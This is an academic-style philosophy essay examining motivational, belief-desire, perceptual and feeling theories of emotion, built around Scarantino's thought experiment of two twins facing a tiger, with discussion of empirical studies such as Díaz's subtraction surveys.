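Cravings and compulsions are a harder case because they also seem to have control precedence. A smoker's craving may interrupt her work, bring cigarettes to mind all morning and return whenever she puts it aside. Someone with a compulsion to wash his hands may be unable to stop even though he knows they are clean. Scarantino could exclude such states because they were not selected to achieve their goals in response to a theme like danger or loss, but then control precedence is not what distinguishes emotions from them.

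The same point suggests a new twin, a man with a compulsion to get away from large striped objects. The compulsion is as urgent as Regular Matt's fear and makes the man just as forgetful and sweaty. If he isn't afraid, he is an unemotional twin for anyone who defines fear by control precedence alone. Scarantino's full definition can deal with him only by appealing to the history of the mechanism that drives him. Many people would find it more natural to say that a man with this behavior and these dispositions is afraid.

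### Fiction, sunsets and the past

Other emotions seem to call for no action. A cinema audience stays seated during a horror film. Someone who admires a sunset has no need to act, and someone who regrets a decision cannot change it. Critics such as Kendall Walton and Christine Tappolet have used such cases to argue that at least some emotions do not motivate.

Frijda answered that the readiness can be for mental action. People who regret a decision are inclined to go over it, wish they had chosen differently and imagine what would have happened if they had. People who are grieving are drawn to think about the person who died and remember what they did together. People moved by a work of art want to go on contemplating it. Such thoughts can interrupt other activities and be very hard to put aside, so they fit the description of control precedence fairly well.

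The two levels of control suggest a further answer for horror films. A viewer may stay in her seat because she knows that the monster cannot reach her, even though she has a real tendency to avoid it. Covering her eyes or gripping the armrest would be some evidence of that tendency. Scarantino has returned to the topic in *How Emotions About Fictional Objects Motivate Behavior* (2026).

The appeal to mental action works better for regret, which has recognisable effects on what a person thinks about, than for quiet admiration of a sunset. If continuing to look at the sunset counts as acting on a tendency, then almost any absorbed attention does too, and a motivational theorist will need another way to say when absorption is emotional.

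### Whether control precedence explains anything

A sceptic might suspect that the theory only redescribes the two Matts. Regular Matt acts in a hurry, overlooks things and trembles, and the proposed explanation is that he has a tendency that makes people hurry, overlook things and tremble. Scarantino regards it as ad hoc when belief-desire theorists try to answer him by calling the desires in emotion "urgent", "information-blocking" and "bodily". They could make the same objection to his theory.

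The charge would succeed if control precedence were only a name for the three marks of emotional action, but the theory claims that it is a single state that causes all three. This claim leads to predictions that go beyond the original story and could turn out to be false. If urgency, narrowed attention and bodily preparation have a common cause, they should tend to grow and fade together. A man who decides not to hit his boss should still show signs of the tendency to do so. A frightened person should find standing still harder than climbing, even if both take the same effort and he thinks standing still is safer.

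They are also somewhat loose. Precedence and Preparation can vary independently, and an emotion may show itself only in thoughts, so Scarantino can accommodate an episode in which some of the marks appear without the others. In his 2024 chapter, he lists as an open question how to confirm or refute motivational theories empirically.

Some states resemble control precedence but involve no emotion. When a patient starts to bleed heavily, a calm surgeon drops everything else to deal with the bleeding and keeps at it through interruptions. The best reply is probably that her concentration is still under her control. If an assistant tells her that the blood is coming from somewhere else, she can change what she is doing, whereas Regular Matt cannot use the advice he remembers. This reply makes the theory more informative, and it shifts the emphasis from how much priority a goal has to whether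 the person could take that priority away, which Frijda's description only partly captures.

### Moors's goal-directed alternative

Moors thinks she can explain Regular Matt's behaviour without a special emotion mechanism. Moors, Boddez and De Houwer (2017), in *The Power of Goal-Directed Processes in the Causation of Emotional and Other Actions*, distinguish two ways a stimulus can lead to an action. In a stimulus-driven process, the person already has a link between the stimulus and a response (S–R). The link may be innate, as when a loud noise makes people startle, or learned, as in a habit. In a goal-directed process, the person represents at least one possible response and an outcome it would produce. The utility of each option depends on how much she values the outcome and how strongly she expects the action to produce it. The option with the highest utility becomes a tendency to act.

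Goal-directed processes run in cycles. A person detects a discrepancy between how things are and a goal. She can reduce it by acting, adopting a different goal or reinterpreting the situation. If she acts, she compares the result with the goal, and the cycle repeats until no discrepancy is left. People usually have several goals at once, so several cycles may run in parallel and compete.

Psychologists often assume that goal-directed processes are slow and need attention. They therefore attribute the first urge in an emotion to a stimulus-driven process, which goal-directed processes then regulate. Scarantino's two levels are arranged in roughly this way. Moors and colleagues reply that a goal-directed process with few options and outcomes may need very little time or attention. They cite an experiment by Bechara and others in which people chose the more advantageous options before they could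 consciously report which these were. Since a goal-directed process can be both quick and sensitive to consequences, they expect it to be the normal source of action, including emotional action. Stimulus-driven processes would matter mainly in two situations. One is when a person has only a general goal and habit determines the details, as when a commuter takes her usual route although roadworks have blocked it. The other is when time or attention is too short for even a simple goal-directed process to finish.

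In the circus case, this would mean that both Matts weigh outcomes, but Regular Matt does it badly. He considers fewer options, and with the tiger approaching, he may think standing still is less likely to help than he did when he watched the documentary. He may also have a competing goal, such as getting away from the tiger immediately, that outweighs the advice. The two men would differ in their goals, their expectations and how much they can process, but not in whether a separate system is active.

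In *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions*, Moors (2026) defends this account as a general theory of behaviour and feelings, "emotional or otherwise", and concludes that science can do without the concept of emotion. In *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026), a reply in the same issue of *Emotion Review*, Scarantino argues that emotional behaviour differs in important ways from behaviour governed by costs and benefits, and that explaining it requires a stimulus-driven process like the one in his own theory. His argument relies on two phenomena, recalcitrance and decisional paralysis.

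An emotion is recalcitrant when it persists despite the person's own judgement. Someone with a phobia may believe that a snake is harmless and still be unable to go near it. If she believes that avoiding the snake achieves nothing, it is hard to see how weighing outcomes could lead her to avoid it. Decisional paralysis is the inability to decide while feeling a strong emotion. A man trapped between two exits may know that either would be better than staying where he is, yet be too frightened to choose. A process for selecting the best available option should get him moving, even if it picks the worse exit.

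Neither case is decisive. A goal-directed theorist can say that the woman avoids the snake to escape the horrible feeling of being near it, or that she still gives a small weight to a terrible outcome. The man at the exits may be running two cycles of equal strength. In her reply, Moors discusses both phenomena and the difference between responding with and without emotional "heat", and maintains that goal-directed cycles explain most of what people call emotions. Other critics accept part of her account. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* agrees that emotional episodes involve decision-making, but argues that recalcitrance requires two kinds of mechanism. Élisabeth Pacherie, in another commentary on Moors, distinguishes two types of goal-directed process and asks whether emotions might keep their scientific standing even if goals drive emotional behaviour.

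In principle, an experiment could decide between the two accounts of Regular Matt's panic. If his behaviour depends on the outcomes he expects, convincing him that the tree is useless and that standing still works should make him stand still. If he is fully convinced and still climbs, something other than expected outcomes is moving him. In practice the test would be difficult because a man with a tiger coming towards him is under extreme pressure. Moors and colleagues admit that when someone acts under such pressure, it is hard to tell a stimulus-driven process from a goal-directed one that ran out of time.

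Moors's account also supports the suspicion that the two Matts differ in what they believe and want. She and her colleagues treat the value of an outcome as dependent on the person's desires, and an expectancy as a belief about what an action will lead to. If such states explain nearly everything the two Matts do, then men who act so differently will rarely have the same beliefs and desires.

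## The belief-desire view: whether the twins believe and want the same

Scarantino assumes that Regular Matt and Twin Matt have the same beliefs and desires when they start running. A belief-desire theorist can challenge this by trying to find something that only the frightened man believes or wants. Whether this would save her theory depends on which version of it she holds.

### From judgements to strong desires

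The belief-desire theory began as a correction to the view that emotions are judgements. Robert Solomon held that a man's anger at John for taking his car is the judgement that John has wronged him, and Martha Nussbaum identifies emotions with judgements of value. In *Insights and Blindspots of the Cognitivist Theory of Emotions*, Scarantino (2010) explains why many philosophers preferred the judgement view to the theory that emotions are feelings of bodily change. Someone can feel guilty about missing a friend's birthday without noticing anything in her body, and the judgement view avoids the feeling theory's difficulty in explaining how emotions can be about things.

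Joel Marks objected in 1982 that judgements are not enough for emotion. As he recalls in *Desire* (2012), he argued that a person could believe that a rabid dog was about to maul him and still not be in an emotional state, unless he also wanted not to be mauled. O. H. Green reached the same conclusion independently. But Solomon thought the judgements were conceptually connected to desires, and Nussbaum thinks they cause desires. Scarantino finds both proposals ad hoc because neither explains why judging something dangerous should bring a desire to avoid it.

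Marks took an emotion to be a belief together with a strong desire. He later explained ordinary motivation by beliefs and desires too, but without requiring the desire to be strong, because people do many things they don't feel deeply about. Someone may go for a walk because she wants to lose weight and thinks walking will help, and feel no emotion. So Marks has to distinguish her walk from a terrified man's flight by the strength of the desire. *Emotion and force* criticises both Solomon and Marks for missing what is distinctive about emotions as causes, a criticism close to Scarantino's.

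### Reisenzein's version: beliefs and desires as causes

Reisenzein (2012), in *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?*, contrasts Marks's view that beliefs and desires are parts of an emotion with his own view that they cause it. Suppose Mary does not want to miss her connecting flight. If she learns that she has missed it, she is unhappy. If she thinks she might miss it, she is afraid, and her fear increases with how likely she thinks this is and how strongly she wants to avoid it.

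Reisenzein attributes these reactions to two hardwired, unconscious mechanisms. One compares each new belief with the person's existing desires, and the other compares it with her existing beliefs. When either mechanism detects a match or a mismatch, it produces a signal, which the person may experience as pleasure, displeasure, surprise, hope or fear. *Emotions as Metarepresentational States of Mind* (Reisenzein, 2009) compares the mechanisms to sense organs that monitor the person's own beliefs and desires instead of the outside world. Reisenzein identifies the emotion with the signal, which then shifts attention, changes the body and influences action.

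He has two main reasons for thinking that an emotion must be something more than the beliefs and desires. First, relief is pleasant, but the aversion behind it is, if anything, unpleasant, so the pleasantness must come from somewhere else. Second, emotions vary in intensity in a way that neither beliefs nor desires do alone. A belief cannot get stronger than certainty, while joy has no definite upper limit, and the intensity of fear depends on both a probability and a desire.

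If Twin Matt has the same belief and an equally strong desire but is not afraid, Marks is wrong about what fear is. Reisenzein can accept the case and keep his definition of emotion by saying that Twin Matt lacks the signal. But he also thinks that under normal conditions, roughly in a healthy adult who is awake, the right beliefs and desires are enough to cause the emotion. To explain why only one of the men is afraid, he would have to say either that the training has disabled a hardwired mechanism or that the men's beliefs or desires differ.

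### Whether Regular Matt wants to escape more

Marks thought that a very strong desire would explain much of what is peculiar about emotional behaviour. According to Scarantino, Marks suggested that someone with such a desire may jump to conclusions, reason badly, or trip because he isn't watching his feet. Marks also thought it natural for physiological changes to accompany the belief and the desire. This describes Regular Matt fairly well. If he behaves this way because his desire to escape is stronger than his twin's, the twins do not have the same desires in the relevant sense.

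Scarantino replies that there is no good reason to think Twin Matt's desire is any weaker. On the Humean picture, one desire is stronger than another if the person acts on it when he cannot satisfy both. A desire is strong in an absolute sense if he would act on it over a great many others. Both men drop whatever else they wanted to do and run, so each man's desire to avoid danger is strong in this sense.

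But this doesn't show that the two desires are equally strong. We could test that with a competing desire that outweighs the desire to get away in one man but not in the other, and the story may contain one. Twin Matt rescues a child and Regular Matt tramples one, although they have the same moral values. By Scarantino's own definition of strength, this is some evidence that Regular Matt has a stronger desire to get away. Scarantino could answer that Regular Matt never weighed the child's safety against his own, because he was too frightened to pay much attention to the child. Marks would probably say that he paid so little attention because his desire to get away was so strong.

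A more serious problem for Marks is that strong desires often make people careful. A climber wants very badly not to fall, so she tests each hold before putting her weight on it. If Regular Matt wants to escape that badly, he seems to have every reason to think about where the exit is.

### What a second's delay costs

An invented example can separate how much a man wants to escape from how much he minds waiting. Suppose that escape is worth 100 to each of the Matts and being caught is worth 0. Each man has a 0.50 chance of choosing an open exit if he chooses at once. If he first looks around for one, two or three seconds, the chance rises to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85, and looking for longer does not help. These figures already allow for the tiger's approach, and both men know them. The value of each option is 100 times the chance of choosing an open exit, minus a penalty for each second spent looking.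 The penalty is 15 for Regular Matt, who minds waiting more, and 4 for Twin Matt.

| Time spent looking | Chance of an open exit | Value to Regular Matt | Value to Twin Matt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 second | 0.70 | 55 | 66 |
| 2 seconds | 0.80 | 50 | 72 |
| 3 seconds | 0.85 | 40 | 73 |

Regular Matt does best to look for one second, and Twin Matt does best to look for three. Looking for two seconds instead of one adds 10 to the expected value of escape, but Regular Matt loses 15 by doing so. Looking for three seconds instead of two adds only 5, but Twin Matt loses only 4. So although the men have the same information and value escape equally, Regular Matt runs with a three in ten chance of finding the door closed, and Twin Matt halves that risk by waiting.

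A stronger desire to escape makes Regular Matt more careful, as it does the climber, and does not make him hurry. If escape were worth 200 to him and each second of delay still subtracted 15, the four options would be worth 100, 125, 130 and 125, and he would look for two seconds instead of one. He hurries only because he counts each second of delay as a large loss.

The belief-desire theorist therefore has to say what makes waiting worse for Regular Matt. It can't be a belief that waiting is more dangerous, because the twins agree about the chances. If it is a desire, such as a wish not to stay where he is for another second, then the twins do not want the same things, and the example does not show that people with the same beliefs and desires can differ in emotion. If it is not a desire, the twins may share all their beliefs and desires, but these do not explain why only Regular Matt hurries.

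The belief-desire theorist will probably say that Regular Matt has a desire not to wait. But Marks, following Wayne Davis, points out that "desire" has two meanings. In the first sense, anyone who is motivated to act has a desire. In the second, a desire is a specific mental state that combines with a belief to motivate someone. Scarantino can agree that Regular Matt desires not to wait in the first sense, since he thinks that an urgent action tendency motivates Matt. The theorist needs a desire in the second sense, and she has to explain how it differs from that tendency.

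Scarantino could also construct another twin who has the new desire but is not afraid of the tiger. This twin is extremely impatient. If a second of waiting also lowers his utility by 15, he will run when Regular Matt does. The desire explains the hurry, but someone can have that desire without fear.

The theorist could describe the desire more specifically, as an aversion to spending another second near something dangerous. It is harder to imagine a man who has this aversion as strongly as Regular Matt does but is not afraid. However, the more the desire resembles fear, the less we learn from being told that fear consists of it. To that extent, Scarantino's charge that "urgent" desires are ad hoc is reasonable.

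### Whether the soldier believes that he can cope

The theorist could instead look for a difference in belief. Both men believe that the tiger is dangerous, but they may differ in what they expect to happen to them. A soldier with years of training may think that he will probably escape, while a bank employee may think that he has almost no chance. Since appraisals include evaluating how well one can cope, the theorist can say that fear involves believing that one is in danger and cannot cope with it. Twin Matt does not believe this, so he is not afraid.

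Reisenzein's formula gives a similar result with nothing added. If Regular Matt thinks the tiger has a six in ten chance of catching him and Twin Matt thinks the chance is one in ten, then Regular Matt should be much more afraid, even if both are equally averse to being caught.

Scarantino used the belief that the tiger is dangerous instead, partly because Green's version of the theory required certainty that the tiger will attack, and people can fear things they think unlikely. Against Reisenzein, Scarantino objects that someone can believe there is an insect in her soup, wish there were not, and feel disgusted rather than afraid. The example doesn't quite work against Reisenzein, whose formula for fear requires uncertainty, because the person is certain about the insect. Using the belief about danger also makes the twins look more alike than they may be, since two people can agree that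 something is dangerous and disagree about how likely it is to harm them.

But we can change the story so that they agree about this too. Suppose an expert whom both men trust tells them that nine out of ten people in their position die. Regular Matt panics. Twin Matt believes the expert but concludes that looking for an exit is still his best chance. He searches calmly and as efficiently as he can, which is good evidence that he still cares whether he lives. Alternatively, suppose Regular Matt has taken a weekend course and is as confident as the soldier that he can deal with a tiger, but panics when he sees one. Calm pessimists and overconfident beginners are both familiar, so neither version seems impossible. The argument only requires that such a soldier be possible, whatever physiological measurements show about real ones.

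In the original story, the men may well have different beliefs about themselves, since Regular Matt expects to panic and Twin Matt expects not to. The theorist might appeal to this difference, but it doesn't help to define fear. Regular Matt's belief is about what his fear will do to him, so a definition of fear that included it would be circular. And the man who took the weekend course panics without having expected to.

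A better reply is that this man believes, on reflection, that he can cope with the tiger, but immediately evaluates it as overwhelming when he sees it. This is plausible, but if the evaluation is not a belief, the original theory was incomplete.

Bonard, in *The Belief–Desire Appraisal Theory of Emotion*, defends a theory that allows for such evaluations. Bonard analyses appraisals as rapid, low-level operations on belief-desire pairs. In a typical emotion, these operations cause coordinated changes in the person's action tendencies, body and feelings. Two men with the same belief-desire pairs could therefore differ in fear if the operations differ. As in Reisenzein's theory, beliefs and desires are central to explaining emotions, but having them is not the same as having the emotion.

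### Fear without the belief

Scarantino also argues that people can be afraid without the belief that the theory requires, as in the recalcitrant fear of a patient with a snake phobia. This objection does not depend on the two Matts, so it would remain even if the theorist found a difference in what they believe or want.

Reisenzein's version requires only that the patient be uncertain, but it faces the same problem. Perhaps she thinks there is a one in a million chance that the snake will hurt her. Her friend may give the same estimate, be just as averse to being hurt, and happily hold the snake. The small probability would not explain why only one of them is afraid.

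The patient may instead be averse to having the snake near her, whether or not it can hurt her. But she is certain that it is near her, and on Reisenzein's account, being certain of something unwanted makes a person unhappy, not afraid. The theorist might also say that the patient has conflicting beliefs, one that she reports and one that guides her behaviour. This can happen, but the theorist would need evidence for the hidden belief besides the fear it is supposed to explain.

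In his 2010 article, Scarantino discusses fear of things that people are not aware of seeing, which he calls "blindfright". Researchers briefly show people an image, then mask it with a second one within 30 milliseconds. People report seeing nothing of the first image, and when asked to guess what it was, they do no better than chance. Yet if the image was frightening, their skin may conduct electricity better, their startle reflex may strengthen, and activity may change in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear.

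A judgement theorist could reply that these people make an unconscious judgement. Scarantino calls this the Elastic Strategy, because it stretches the notion of judgement to fit each counterexample until the theory is either untestable or trivially true. But blindfright is a weaker counterexample than the phobia, because someone who thinks that fear has to be felt can deny that these bodily and neural responses amount to fear, whereas nobody doubts that the phobic patient is afraid.

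Scarantino also doubts that people who act on an emotion always have time to form a belief and a desire and combine them in an inference, since they often act very quickly. When people act this quickly without emotion, philosophers such as John Searle say that they form an intention while acting, without first reasoning from a belief and a desire. Scarantino points out that a belief-desire theorist can't say this about fear, because on her view an action is emotional only if the beliefs and desires that make up the emotion cause it.

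This argument is weaker than the one about phobias. A driver who brakes at a red light wants to avoid an accident and believes that the light is red, but she doesn't need time to reason from one to the other, because she has had the desire for years and acquires the belief by looking. Judgements can also be quick. Scarantino himself reports the reply that people judge it wrong to set someone on fire as quickly as they are frightened by a dark shape in the woods.

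### Yip's Humean account of emotional action

In *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*, Yip agrees with Scarantino that emotions are not combinations of beliefs and desires, but holds that a belief and a desire lie behind every intentional action. Yip thinks that an emotion begins with a perception-like evaluation, which may persist even when it conflicts with the person's beliefs. An airline passenger, for example, may believe that she is perfectly safe and still be afraid. The emotion then changes the person's body and modulates her desires, creating some and strengthening or weakening others. What she does depends on the resulting desires and on her beliefs about how to satisfy them.

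Yip thinks that fear acts directly on several specific desires, rather than simply producing a desire for safety and leaving the person to work out how to achieve it. One of these, which is probably innate, is the desire to move away from the feared object. Others are learned, so someone who has often called for help when frightened may come to want to reach for her phone. Such desires usually promote safety, but not always. If the nearest exit is just behind the tiger, moving away from the tiger also takes the person further from the exit.

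Yip uses this to explain what happens at the closed door. Regular Matt wants to be safe and may believe that standing still is the best way to do that, but he wants even more to move away from the tiger. He acts on the stronger desire, as people generally do. To explain why he overlooks useful information, Yip borrows Neil Sinhababu's idea that a desire draws attention to whatever the person associates with it. Regular Matt is attending to the tiger and to ways of getting farther from it, so he has little attention left for the documentary. Yip attributes Regular Matt's trembling directly to the emotion, not to any desire.

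Yip's explanation of the hurry also avoids the difficulty Marks faced. People deliberate to compare their desires and to find out how best to satisfy them. If one desire is much stronger than the rest and they are certain how to satisfy it, they have little to deliberate about. Regular Matt can be certain that moving away from the tiger will satisfy a desire to move away from it. In terms of the invented example, his chance of success is 1 from the start, so looking around cannot improve it. He would stop to look only if he were thinking about a different goal, such as finding an open exit.

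Yip says that Twin Matt has "the same belief-desire pair" as Regular Matt but lacks the strong desire to move away from the tiger. If Yip is right, the two men do not want the same things. The claims are compatible if the shared pair concerns reaching safety and the desire to move away is an additional one that fear has strengthened in Regular Matt.

This does not help Marks, however, because he takes the strong desire to be part of the emotion, while Yip takes it to be an effect. On Yip's view, Twin Matt lacks the desire because he is not afraid. Yip can therefore reject Scarantino's claim that the same beliefs and desires motivate both men, and still accept his conclusion that fear does not consist of beliefs and desires.

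The remaining disagreement with Scarantino is narrower, as Yip observes that what Scarantino calls rational control looks much like the ordinary interaction of beliefs and desires, and allows that the two accounts may describe the same mechanisms in different words. One substantial difference is that Scarantino gives fear the overall goal of safety, whereas Yip treats the desire for safety as only one of the desires that fear affects. A useful test would be a man who is convinced that the only way out is behind the tiger. He should at least be tempted to run past the animal if his fear is directed at safety, but would feel pulled in the other direction if he mainly wants to move away from it.

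Wiegman objects that the urges in emotion are not desires, because a desire should stop moving a person once he registers that he has satisfied it. In DeLancey's example, an enraged man keeps shooting a dog after it is dead. If he wanted the dog dead, he should have stopped. Yip answers that people can also want to be engaged in an activity, and the man might want to be shooting the dog. Satisfying a desire also need not end the emotion that produced it. A woman who wanted to humiliate a colleague and has done so may still be angry because the colleague has not apologised.

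The appeal to continuing activities makes it easy to find a desire behind any behaviour, since we can always say that the person wanted to go on doing what he was doing. Yip tries to prevent this by requiring an account of how evolution or the person's past linked the desire to the emotion. Such an account is easy to give for a desire to move away from predators, but it is less obvious what it would be for a desire to keep shooting a dead dog.

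## The feeling and perceptual views: whether the twins could feel the same

Someone who no longer thinks beliefs and desires explain the difference between the two Matts may still say that they differ because only Regular Matt feels dread. Scarantino answers by supposing that both men have whatever feeling a theorist identifies with fear, and that Twin Matt still goes calmly to the exit. This supposition is harder to assess than the claim that they share their beliefs, because it is less clear what counts as having the same feeling.

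### Döring's felt representation of danger

The philosopher Sabine Döring denies that all motivation comes from beliefs and desires. On her view, as Scarantino presents it, fear of a tiger is a felt representation of the tiger as dangerous, and it motivates because it is felt. Scarantino raises three objections. Many feelings, such as the feeling of a chair against one's back, don't motivate anyone, so Döring needs to explain why the feeling of fear does. Her view also rules out emotions that motivate people without being felt, although some experiments suggest these exist. Most importantly, both Matts may have the felt representation while only Regular Matt reacts to it with urgency, poor use of information and trembling.

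The last objection depends on what the two men are supposed to share. A mountaineer who looks over an edge may be vividly aware of the drop in a way she wasn't when she read its height on a map, and still place her feet calmly. If a felt representation of danger is only this vivid awareness, Twin Matt can have it. But Döring includes an affect in the representation. If that affect is the dread of a frightened person, it is much less clear that a soldier could have it and remain entirely calm. Scarantino says only that both men may well have the felt representation, and does not describe what it would be like for Twin Matt.

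### Prinz's valence markers and the calming pill

Jesse Prinz's 2004 theory is more detailed, and so easier to test. He thought that an emotion combines an embodied appraisal with a valence marker. An embodied appraisal is a perception, conscious or not, of changes in one's body. In fear, this perception may register a racing heart, and it represents danger because its function is to respond to danger. A valence marker is a reinforcer that amounts to the instruction "more of this" or "less of this".

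In fear, "this" refers to the fear itself, not the tiger. The frightened person therefore has the goal of changing how he feels and looks for an action that will achieve it. Prinz contrasted fear with hunger, which he thought also contains a command to eat. In his terms, fear gives a person a reason to run but does not impel him to.

Scarantino applies the twin argument to Prinz's marker. Both Matts could be in a state that they want less of, and one of them could calmly set about ending it. Scarantino then suggests a reply that Prinz had not given. Markers might differ in intensity, and a very unpleasant state might distract a person so much that he acts at once, gathers little information and misjudges it. Scarantino accepts that this could arguably explain the urgency and shortsightedness of emotional action.

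This concession weakens the twin argument against Prinz. If intense displeasure makes Regular Matt hurry, then a twin with equally intense displeasure should hurry too, unless something holds him back. So Scarantino can say that the twins share an unpleasant feeling, but not that it is equally strong in both. He could withdraw the concession, since displeasure does not always make people hasty. Someone with a severe toothache, for example, may spend an hour comparing dentists. But then he would have to explain why fear makes people hurry when toothache may not.

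Scarantino relies more on an objection about what frightened people try to do. If fear aimed only at ending itself, a calming pill would serve Regular Matt as well as flight, and he could even run towards the tiger so as to die sooner, but frightened people do neither. Their fear does fade once they are safe, but this doesn't show that it aimed at its own disappearance, just as the fact that eating ends hunger doesn't show that hunger aims at ending itself.

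Prinz could answer that Regular Matt also wants to live, and that this desire rules out the pill. But then the desire, not the fear, would be directing him away from the tiger. A better case for Prinz is a passenger who is terrified of flying though sure the plane is safe. She may well take a sedative, and his theory explains why. But she would probably still feel a strong urge to get off if the doors reopened. Her fear seems to be directed at getting away from the plane, while her wish to stop being afraid is a further desire, like the one people have about any unpleasant state. Prinz has since moved closer to Scarantino, who in his 2024 chapter classifies a later theory by Shargel and Prinz as broadly motivational.

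A separate difficulty for the embodied appraisal is that, if a perception of the body matters only because it carries information about danger, a state unconnected with the body could carry the same information. *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* quotes a critic who makes the point generally: "One could easily represent the same content without the bodily change". Twin Matt, whose pulse stays steady, could then represent the danger just as Regular Matt does.

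### Tappolet and the lion tamer

In *Emotion and Perception*, Christine Tappolet (2016) holds that emotions are perceptual experiences of values such as danger, rather than judgements. Her theory does not add a marker to the perception. Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, adds that such experiences do not require concepts, so a child could experience a dog as dangerous before she could judge that it was.

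Scarantino objected in 2024 that a lion tamer perceives the lion as dangerous but is not motivated to avoid it, let alone urgently. He concludes that we grasp what the world is like through perception, whereas emotions motivate behaviour. The tamer differs from Twin Matt, who wants to get away from the tiger and lacks only the urgency. If the example works, someone can perceive danger without any motive to avoid it.

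Perceptual theorists can reply that the tamer does not emotionally experience the lion as dangerous, though he may judge that it could kill him and can see its teeth and notice that it is restless. As Naar (2023) explains in *Emotions and the Action Analogy*, perceptual theorists typically hold that fear represents danger in a way that no other mental state can, just as seeing blue represents blue in a way that nothing else does. A colour-blind driver can know that the top traffic light is red from its position, without seeing the red. The tamer and Twin Matt would know about danger in a similarly indirect way.

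The reply is reasonable, but the theorist still has to explain what the tamer is missing. The driver cannot tell red from green by looking, so we can describe what he is missing without mentioning his behavior. The tamer has no such deficit, since he can tell a dangerous lion from a sleepy one at least as well as a frightened visitor can. If the theorist says that the tamer lacks the unpleasantness of fear, her view comes close to the one Prinz used to hold. If she says that he lacks the sense of having to get away, she has made a motivation part of the perception.

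Tappolet could also say that the tamer is afraid but has no tendency to avoid the lion, since she doubts that every emotion motivates. Real tamers may be afraid and approach the lion anyway because it is their job, so the example needs a tamer who feels no urge to leave. If Tappolet called even this tamer afraid because of how he perceives the lion, she would probably have to say the same about Twin Matt. She would then avoid the counterexample by rejecting Scarantino's description of it, but something other than fear would have to explain Regular Matt's panic.

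Massin disagrees with the perceptual theory for a different reason. We ordinarily say that we fear the tiger because it is dangerous. But if fear is itself the experience of the danger, he argues, our reason for fearing the tiger can only be something like its sharp teeth. He prefers the view that people first perceive, or seem to perceive, the danger and then react to it with fear. If he is right, the twins can fully share the perception of danger even though only Regular Matt reacts to it with fear. The perceptual theorist's reply about the lion tamer would also fail, because people could experience danger without yet fearing it.

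### James's subtraction argument

William James's theory implies that Matt is afraid and Twin Matt is not, because it holds that fear is the feeling of one's own bodily changes, and Twin Matt has almost none to feel. James supported the theory with what philosophers now call the subtraction argument. He argued that if we imagine a strong emotion and then take away all the feelings of its bodily symptoms, nothing emotional remains, only "a cold and neutral state of intellectual perception". That is a fair description of Twin Matt's awareness of the tiger.

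A shared feeling is difficult to add to this version of the story. If Twin Matt doesn't tremble or sweat, he can't feel himself trembling or sweating as Regular Matt does. Scarantino could borrow an idea from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who allows that the brain can produce some of the same states "as if" the body had changed. Or he could give Twin Matt real bodily changes with a different cause. Suppose Twin Matt has just sprinted up several flights of stairs when he sees the tiger. He feels his heart pounding and his hands sweating, and he recognises the danger, but he calmly looks for the exit. He seems no more afraid than before. So these sensations, even together with the thought of danger, are not enough for fear. A follower of James would reply that the sight of the tiger has to cause the sensations, but then fear depends on the cause of the feeling as well as the feeling itself.

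Some versions of the subtraction remove more than others. Díaz, in *Emotions and the body*, quotes a similar passage from Carl Lange, who arrived at a theory like James's. Lange asks what remains of a man's fear if his pulse is calm, his colour normal, his movements "quick and sure" and his thoughts clear. This man is almost Twin Matt. But clear thoughts and sure movements are not bodily sensations, and anyone who agrees that his fear has gone may be responding to them. Scarantino can therefore accept Lange's intuition and explain it by the missing tendency to act.

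Other philosophers do not share James's intuition. Martha Nussbaum writes that she would not doubt her grief if she discovered that her pulse had never risen above sixty.

### Díaz's test of the intuition

James claimed that most people agree with him when asked. Díaz tested this claim in two online studies. In the first, he recruited 218 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 189 who finished the survey and passed a control question. Each participant considered either fear, anger or sadness. Those in the fear group wrote down a very dangerous situation, imagined facing it, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes") whether they would be afraid. They then imagined feeling none of the symptoms on James's list, such as a quickened heartbeat, shallow breathing and trembling lips, and rated whether they would still consider themselves afraid.

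Across the three emotions, the average rating fell from 3.76 to 3.09, which is still above the midpoint of the scale. About three-quarters of participants answered "probably yes" or "definitely yes" to the second question. Their answers did not depend on their scores on a test of cognitive reflection or on their self-reported awareness of their bodies.

Imagined fear may tell us little about real fear, so in the second study Díaz asked people to recall in detail an occasion on which they had been extremely afraid, angry or sad, a standard way of producing an emotion in an experiment. He analysed the answers of the 73 people who reported feeling the emotion. On a scale from 0 to 6, their average rating fell from 4.05 to 3.45 when they imagined feeling no changes in their bodies. Díaz reports that 93.5 per cent still gave a rating above 0, which matches 58 of the 62 people who had reported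 both the emotion and some bodily changes. The other 11 had reported no bodily changes even before they were asked to imagine having none.

The results are strong evidence against James's claim that most people share his intuition, but weaker evidence against his theory, because people may be wrong about what would remain of their fear. Díaz answers that a theory of emotion has to be about the states people refer to when they call themselves afraid, or it becomes a theory of something else. This is a good reason not to ignore their answers, although people may use "afraid" for more than one kind of state. Checking whether ratings are above 0 is also a weak test, since a person who answered 1 would have lost nearly all of the emotion.

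The reasons people gave are more relevant to the twins than the ratings. In the first study, about a third of those who thought the emotion would remain referred to their evaluation of the situation, for instance that it could end badly. Twin Matt thinks so too, so some of these participants might say that he is afraid, contrary to Scarantino's argument. But the fear group had imagined away only the listed symptoms, and could still imagine wanting desperately to get away and being unable to think of anything else. The list for anger included "no impulse to vigorous action", which comes closer to Twin Matt's condition. A direct test would describe a man who sees the danger and feels no urge at all, and ask people whether he is afraid.

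### Feeling one's body ready to act

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni keep James's idea that emotions are feelings of the body but change what the feelings are about. In *Getting Bodily Feelings Into Emotional Experience in the Right Way*, they argue that these feelings are best understood as feelings of readiness for action. A frightened person feels his whole body getting ready to avoid something, rather than noticing a fast heartbeat, a dry mouth and tense legs as separate events. An angry person feels his whole body getting ready to retaliate.

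Deonna and Teroni call such feelings attitudes, comparing them to belief and desire. A father can believe that his daughter is at daycare or desire that she be there. He can also be afraid that she is there, if he has heard of a shooting nearby, or angry that she is there, if he and his ex-wife had agreed that she would be at a singing lesson. The content is the same in each case, but the attitude differs. *Emotions as Attitudes* objects that if all emotions are judgements or perceptions, as rival theories claim, they can differ only in what people judge or perceive. On the attitudinal theory, fear and anger are different attitudes, just as belief and desire are.

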